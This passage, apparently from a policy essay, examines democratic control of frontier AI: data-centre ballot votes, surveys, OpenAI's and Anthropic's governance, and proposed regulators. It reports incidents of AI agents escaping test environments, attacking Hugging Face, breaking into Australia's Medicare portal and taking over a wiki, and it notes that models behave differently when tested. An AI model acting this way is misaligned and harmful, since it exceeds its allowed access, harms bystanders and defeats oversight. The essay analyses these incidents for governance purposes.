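Some communities also voted directly on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) cites the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia, which counted 41 measures on 3 November, all local. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

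Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them. Nine of these 40 results were not binding. Several accounts wrongly reported all 40 as new restrictions. Crowell & Moring, for instance, wrote that voters had passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
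| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated rezonings and other binding measures that favoured data centres | 6 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |

WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gives a national total of 47 measures, possibly because it includes six votes that Ballotpedia recorded earlier in the year.

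Most of these votes were binding, unlike the consultations. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. This gives residents a lasting power to reject such projects, much as Pettit wanted. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures.

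### Were these votes about AI?

Opposition to data centres was partly about AI, but the evidence points more to local costs. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, describes their August 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry. Angela Huffman, who organised opposition to a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, objected to tax incentives for developers and to how little say residents had, but told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general.

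Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* interprets the issue more broadly, calling data centres a "convenient proxy" for debates about the future and about the power of technology billionaires. This is plausible, since nobody in Piqua could vote on whether OpenAI should release Astra. CBS News also found that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI.

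One way to test whether opposition to data centers is mainly about costs would be to see whether most of it disappears when a developer pays for its own power and water and does not raise local bills. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that projects that fund their own infrastructure may be better placed to meet local concerns, but the votes did not test this.

Even voters who meant to judge AI could say very little about how to govern it. Someone who wants stricter testing of models and someone who wants no more models at all could both vote to ban a data centre. The developer can also build in another town. National Law Review points out that the new limits may reduce competition for existing data centres and let them charge higher rents, so some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain could benefit.

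### Whom people want in charge

Pollsters can ask more directly who should govern AI, but their results seem to conflict. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 University of Toronto survey in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report that people tended to prefer governments to companies.

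| Survey | People | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 2023 | 24,000 in 21 countries | Who should regulate AI? | AI companies |
| Toronto, 2023 | The same people | Do you trust technology companies to regulate themselves? | 21% said yes |
| Survey cited by Rose | Americans | Trust in independent experts, the federal government or industry | Independent experts |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 14,239 in seven countries | Rules from government authorities or technology firms | Government, by a small margin |

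Much of the conflict between the surveys comes from their questions. People may say that companies should regulate AI because they think whoever makes a dangerous product has a duty to control it, and still doubt that companies will do so. Someone who trusts experts most, government second and companies least would choose experts in the survey Rose cites and government in Lundgren and Tallberg's, without being inconsistent. The samples also differ, and Americans may have reasons to distrust their government that Germans or Indians don't share.

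### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. In a conjoint experiment, people chose between two proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

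Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also favoured government over firms and international over national rules, but by only about three points each.

These gaps somewhat understate people's preferences. For any given feature, the two proposals matched in about 43% of pairs, so that feature could not affect the choice. Allowing for this, safety proposals beat innovation proposals about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference, and government proposals beat those from firms about 53% of the time, which is close to an even split.

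Preferences also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. On AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured government more strongly than others did, but favoured safety less strongly.

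Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the dominant approaches to AI regulation don't match what citizens want, especially the American emphasis on innovation and self-regulation. Their results support this well on safety but only weakly on who should write the rules. They also suggest that rules people like are more likely to last and be followed, which is a claim about sociological legitimacy. Because "government authorities" could mean a parliament, a minister or an independent agency, the experiment can't show whether people want experts in charge.

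### If the public asks for expert regulators

If better polls showed that most people wanted an independent expert agency to govern frontier AI, that would help the AI safety side answer Estlund's objection that knowledge alone gives nobody authority, because the agency's claim to authority would also rest on public support. But an elected legislature would still have to delegate power to the agency, and people might change their minds. Rose reports that Democrats and independents were less likely to trust the federal government, probably because Republicans ran it, so some of the support for experts may reflect distrust of whoever holds office.

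The result would be awkward for those in AI ethics who say the people affected should decide, because many of those people would be asking someone else to decide. Supporters of that view could reply that the people a system harms most may want a say even if everyone else is happy to give theirs up, and that a poll can miss these people as easily as a citizens' assembly can.

Pettit's distinction lets both sides accept the poll. People can have experts write the rules and keep the power to challenge them, just as someone who hires an accountant can still dispute the tax return. The agency would have to publish its reasons, and anyone it put at risk would need a right to a hearing, including small minorities and people abroad. For frontier AI, they would need that right before a release, because a court can annul a fraud-scoring law years later but can't recall a model once its weights have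 been public.

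## How AI companies govern themselves, and to whom they answer

Before a frontier model goes on sale, the company that built it usually decides whether it is safe enough. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and in June 2026 the White House held back particular models. But the advocacy group ARI points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Rost therefore treats the companies' voluntary commitments as the governance that actually applies to the most capable systems.

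Critics call it a democratic deficit that a few companies make decisions that put hospitals, banks and governments at risk, while the people exposed can neither appoint nor remove the decision-makers. The criticism concerns normative legitimacy, and input legitimacy in particular, so companies could not answer it with a good safety record. Abiri regards the written "constitutions" and guardrails that developers give their models as a kind of public rule-making that no public has authorised. Company-run forums and surveys don't change this, because the company decides what to do with the answers.

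OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up unusual structures to keep investors from having final control. Bovens's accountability test of information, debate and consequences helps to show how far these structures make the companies answerable to everyone else.

### OpenAI: a nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board could dismiss the chief executive without a vote by investors.

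In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board, including Helen Toner, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board. Dismissal was the most severe consequence the board could impose, but the employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, could impose a worse one, because the nonprofit would have controlled very little if they had left. The board also never told the public in any detail what Altman had supposedly concealed.

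A year later OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits in those states, reviewed the plan and negotiated changes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the resulting terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

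OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) covers all three parts of Bovens's test, at least on paper. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the change. Disputes go to a San Francisco court.

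Under state law, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She therefore legally represents the Kenyan hospital that a release might expose to attack, although she is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has about a million people.

The critics behind Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) thought the outcome much better than the original proposal, but they found several weak points:

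- Almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board. The second is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding one.
- Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. A director who seems too devoted to the mission could lose the job.
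- An unpublished document from 2024 apparently defines the safety committee's exact powers.
- The foundation gets extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason of its own to prefer speed.

The arrangement faced a test in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond published material and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*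 (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that its response to the attack had been extensive and transparent, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found.

California brought the case under its laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, which apply to ordinary businesses too. If the allegations are true, the state did not get the information it needed from a year of regular access to OpenAI's leaders, and had to go to court.

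### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic counterbalances its investors with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and they alone elect their successors.

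The trust's powers matter more now that the company has public shareholders. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

The filings for the sale describe how control of the company is divided. The trust holds a single share that pays nothing but lets it elect a majority of the directors, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but another special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Any four of the seven can decide how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

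NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that even if the trustees of Anthropic's trust thought a planned release was reckless, the trust could not itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to act through the seven-seat board. The trust fills three seats alone, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that a board committee must agree to the appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control this committee. So if the founders' three directors backed Amodei, the trustees would need the vote of someone the founders had accepted.

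In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the latest filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects it to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

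This structure may well protect Anthropic from shareholders who want profits above all else, but it does not make the company accountable to the public. The company warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable projects for the sake of its mission. Securities law provides information by punishing companies that mislead investors, but the debate takes place among trustees, directors and founders. The people a model endangers cannot question or replace the trustees. They also cannot sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, because Delaware law lets only shareholders do that at a public benefit corporation. Two elected officials can intervene at OpenAI because it has a nonprofit parent, which Anthropic lacks.

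### Rules that a company can rewrite

Each leading developer also has a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of danger requires. The company writes these rules, interprets them, decides whether it has kept them and can amend them whenever it chooses.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In a close race, that exception covers most situations in which pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

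A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will take the lead and the public may be no safer. But while a borrower who no longer thinks it wise to repay a loan has to persuade the lender, Anthropic released itself from its promise without needing the agreement of anyone who had relied on it.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ARI says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and sets penalties for breaking it, but they may revise it, even to relax their own rules, if they publish their reasons.

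### Evaluators by invitation

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would match the pledge. An embedded evaluator could learn much more than an outside tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks. Someone watching the training runs might have noticed before Hugging Face did that OpenAI's agents were leaving their test environment. But Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

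Because the pledges are voluntary, the company chooses which evaluators to let in and on what terms. A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The evaluators can warn the company's leaders and, if their terms allow, the public, but the leaders still decide whether to stop. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will keep this pledge but will not slow its own development unless the whole industry does.

The White House accord is similar. Six executives signed it the same month: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". No law specifies what a company must do after a bad report from the accord's external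 auditor.

AI companies choose their own auditors, as listed American companies do, but AI audits lack the safeguards that support financial audits. A public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. If AI audits had comparable safeguards, it would matter less that AI companies choose their own auditors.

### The Medicare portal

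An incident in Australia shows how these arrangements work when something goes wrong. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what happened next from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

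| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another government body, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
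| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as "low" and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI in public |

OpenAI did poorly at informing Australia, which heard nothing for 83 days after the breach, even though the company knew about it for at least 29 of them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia's specialists made a similar judgement, and a briefing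 for their minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. Technical specialists on both sides missed why the public would care that a foreign company's program had broken into Medicare.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the Australian committee had 12 members from several parties, and that its chair called the rogue-agent incident "utterly unacceptable" during a public hearing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who apologised.

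The consequences so far have mostly been embarrassment and promises. OpenAI said it would now notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The government is considering whether the hack broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but that power was little help here because the agent did the damage before there was anything to release.

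OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. That description is fair, and the lack of a standard is a good argument for a legal duty to report such behaviour.

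### What can be said for the companies

The Medicare case also supports part of the companies' defence. OpenAI, not Services Australia, found the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email. ARI, which wants binding public standards, accepts that much of the expertise is inside the labs. Companies can act faster than governments. By October OpenAI was monitoring its training runs in real time, while the Australian government does not plan to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

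Companies also have to obey the law and keep their customers, but these constraints tend to take effect late or to protect people other than those harmed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. Customers can leave a company that treats them badly, but the breach hurt Services Australia as a bystander, with no business to take elsewhere.

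A harder objection is that the state may be no more trustworthy than the companies. California's agreement with OpenAI begins with a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A government with that much at stake might go easy on both companies, although California did sue OpenAI. In Australia, the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to say nothing publicly about the breach unless both sides agreed.

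We know about that wish because a senator asked for the documents and the minister had to produce them. California has subpoenaed comparable records from OpenAI but says it has had little success. Governments can be just as secretive and self-interested as companies, but voters can remove them and legislatures can demand their papers. The companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons to involve them closely in making the rules, but, as Estlund argued about doctors, such advantages do not give anyone the right to decide what risks other people must bear.

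### Charters and board seats

The most ambitious plan to change who controls AI companies comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October but has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Each company's board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a specialist in technical safety.

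Two or three seats would not give the public control. On a board of seven, the union representative and the public-interest advocate would lose any vote in which the other five agreed, which Arnstein would call placation. Who appointed the advocate would also matter a great deal, since a company would probably choose a friendly one. But directors can see documents and question executives, which would help with information and debate. The employees who knew about the German wiki could have told one of these directors.

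Other parts of the framework have more force. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Companies would also have to renew their charters every ten years, which would let elected politicians decide that a company should no longer be in the business, a power they now lack.

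The framework has serious gaps. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which firms it would cover. Congress might also hesitate to close a firm worth more than $1 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, especially if hospitals and government agencies depended on its models. Ten years is also a long time between reviews for this industry, since neither Anthropic nor ChatGPT existed ten years before Jayapal released her framework.

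## Expert regulators and their democratic accountability

Congress could review an AI company's charter every ten years, but it could not test each new model between reviews. Legislatures usually give such work to a specialist agency, and many people in AI safety want one for frontier AI. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent of him. The ruling made it much harder to create an independent agency of this kind in the United States.

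### Why legislatures delegate

The most obvious reason to let a regulator set the details of AI rules is its expertise. If Congress wanted to regulate only the most capable models, it could cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Thomas (2026) proposes this starting threshold in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, and only a handful of models reach it. But it measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Better training methods could make a model below the threshold just as dangerous, and Congress can take years to amend a law. A regulator could change the threshold much sooner and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities, as Thomas recommends.

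Agencies can also make decisions more consistent. The federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 ended through informal negotiations, so other developers learned little about what the government would expect of them. If an agency publishes a rule in advance, every company can see what it has to do.

Politicians may also delegate decisions to protect a policy from themselves. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a well-meaning government can get worse results if it is free to change course at any time. This became a standard argument for independent central banks, since a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and deal with inflation later. A government might likewise want a popular AI model on sale before an election because any harm would probably come afterwards. Officials with long, fixed terms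 have less reason to hurry. Legislators may also delegate so that they have someone else to blame.

### How elected bodies keep control

Suppose Congress tells an agency to test frontier models for severe cyber risks. Several controls would apply:

- The statute limits what the agency may do. The agency could not ban a model for putting translators out of work, and courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims an extraordinary power.
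- The agency has to consult the public before it makes a binding rule, and give reasons for the final version.
- People and companies that the rule injures can ask a court to strike it down. Since 2024, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency.
- Congress sets the agency's budget and can question its officials.
- The president nominates its leaders, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them, though Congress has often tried to restrict his reasons.

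These controls work better against an agency that does too much than against one that does too little. A developer can sue over a rule that blocks the release of its model, but a hospital would find it much harder to challenge an agency that allowed a dangerous model to be released, because American courts generally presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law.

Congress doesn't watch agencies closely. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that it relies on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from the people an agency has harmed or ignored. This saves Congress much effort, but people can only complain about problems they know about.

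Taking a power back is also harder than giving it away, a problem Justice Neil Gorsuch described in a separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals. Congress can delegate a power by simple majorities if the president agrees. It is supposed to be able to take the power back, but a president who wants to keep it can often prevent this with a veto, because Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

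### From an FDA for algorithms to licences for frontier AI

The idea of an expert AI regulator is older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. He doubted that lawsuits would be enough, because it can be hard to trace an injury to a flaw in a program that learns from data. His agency would sort algorithms by risk, set standards for them, and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before sale.

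In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a licensing framework that September, but Congress did not create the agency. Critics suspected that large companies wanted licences because small competitors could not afford them. The suspicion was reasonable, though it applies to almost any costly safety rule.

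In 2025 the two senators tried again with a bill to set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted that civil-liberties advocates and industry would both question why an energy department should approve AI systems rather than a new independent commission. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress could hardly give such a commission the power to approve them.

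### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes much less than Altman did in 2023. It recommends building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents, and they would face penalties for breaking these rules.

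The blueprint says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Yet if it had been law in September, OpenAI could still have released Astra regardless of what CAISI found. By Bovens's test, the public would get much more information and somewhat more debate, but a bad evaluation would have no automatic consequence. OpenAI reasonably argues that a new institution should build its skills before it takes on new duties. But the blueprint also lets a company release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, so a Congress that wanted to end the evaluations could underfund them without many voters noticing.

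In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States.

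Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, complained that these plans included little detail about how the body would work, especially when a company disputed a finding. He set out a detailed design of his own.

| Proposal | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | What it can block | Who can appeal |
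|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The administration | Taxpayers for evaluations, developers for audits | Nothing | There is no release decision to appeal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Unsettled | Industry | Release in the US, once review is mandatory | Unsettled |
| The Treasury's version | Unsettled, with the SEC as supervisor | Industry, if it follows FINRA | Unsettled | Unsettled |
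| Thomas's design | Developers elect the industry members; the board chooses the independent ones, subject to a government veto | Companies that supply computing power | Public release and use inside the company | Developers |

The last row covers a danger that the blueprint's evaluations would miss. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was unreleased, so a test required only before public release would have come too late. Thomas would require tests before a company used a model internally and would have examiners audit the model's training.

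Anthropic also published a framework in June. According to Thomas, it covers companies based on their finances, whereas the EU's AI Act uses a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Amodei has since gone further than OpenAI's blueprint by asking that the government be able to halt development.

None of these plans had become law by the end of July, and the Treasury's was still under review. The White House accord in September did not set up a regulator either.

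Congress has its own bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that depend on a developer's size. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there in early September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

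PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) says that the bill would exempt companies' assessment reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a blanket exemption would also hide any evidence that the regulator had ignored a warning, so it would be better to release the reports with the dangerous details removed.

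### One release under a FINRA-style regulator

If Thomas's design became law and a company wanted to release a model as capable as Astra, the public would have some say at the beginning and end of the process, and almost none in between.

1. Long before the release, the body's technical staff draft the tests, its board adopts them, and the government supervisor approves them. The public could comment on draft rules if the supervisor published them, as the SEC does with FINRA's.
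2. While the company trains the model, examiners check its data and methods. The company's safety officer, who may need a licence from the body, can report a danger to its board. The public may not know that the model exists.
3. The company submits the finished model for testing. Some results may be classified, because they would show how to carry out an attack. The public has no part in this either.
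4. If the model fails and the company objects, the two sides try to settle. The company can then appeal to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. If the model passes, a hospital that thinks the test was too easy has no matching right of appeal.
5. After the release, the supervisor can suspend the model or fine the company. People can complain, lobby their representatives or sue over harm that has already happened.

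The public's best opportunity to influence expert regulation comes when the regulator writes its rules, before anyone knows which model they will affect. Most hospitals, unlike large companies, cannot afford to follow that process. One remedy would be a public advocate for AI, modeled on those in many American states who represent households when a power company asks to raise its prices. With a security clearance, the advocate could see a model's test results and appeal a decision to approve it.

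Much would also depend on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and ten from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar majority of independent members. Developers would elect the industry members, but each new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group, because Thomas thinks the board can work only if companies respect it. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could then block any independent candidate by withholding their support. This could easily favor candidates who are agreeable to the industry, and the supervisor's power to veto candidates would not help if the industry had already blocked the independent-minded ones.

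The Council on Foreign Relations is also worried about funding. It compares the plan to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies whose debts they rated, and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what counts as safe. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money. This would guard well against pressure from one company, but less well against pressure from the industry as a whole.

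The Council also doubts that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality and tested only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear. A wider remit would address that concern, but the body would then need labour economists as well as engineers.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute let him dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He cited none of these grounds and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

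A fired member of the Federal Trade Commission relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld a law barring the president from removing commissioners without cause. The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the law violated the separation of powers. It reasoned that an official who writes binding rules, punishes companies for breaking them and sues on the government's behalf uses executive power, all of which the Constitution gives to the president.

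Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion argues from democratic accountability as well as constitutional history. Voters elect one president, who cannot carry out every law himself, so other officials act for him. If he can't dismiss them, voters can't fairly hold him responsible for what they do, and voters can't dismiss the officials either. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, it becomes hard to tell whom to blame. He also denied that independent agencies escape politics, arguing that an agency the president doesn't control tends to follow Congress instead and does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance".

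Gorsuch added that such agencies had never been as expert as their supporters hoped. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman who seems to have got his seat through party loyalty. Gorsuch also pointed out that even technical experts have to choose between competing values when they make policy. But he worried about what the ruling meant for the agencies' powers to make rules and judge disputes. He suggested that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but not a coordinated attack by several. He wanted the courts to return those powers to Congress and the judiciary.

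Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two other justices joined, also made a democratic argument. Elected Congresses created these agencies, and more than a dozen elected presidents accepted them. In her view, politicians who answer to voters should choose between responsiveness and impartiality, and six judges had taken that choice from them. She also thought presidents already had plenty of influence. They named the FTC's chair, helped shape its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

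She warned that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. The law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners to belong to one party, but a president can get around this limit by dismissing everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

Roberts's argument is strongest when a decision is visible and voters care about it. If a president ordered the release of a model that then shut down the power grid, voters would know whom to blame. But if he quietly dismissed an official who had refused to approve a supporter's model, voters would have to hear about it and then weigh it against everything else he had done, and a second-term president cannot run again anyway. Favouritism seems a bigger danger for an AI regulator than for most agencies because there are so few frontier developers and so much money depends on each release.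 But under Sotomayor's position, commissioners with seven-year terms can obstruct a president elected to change course.

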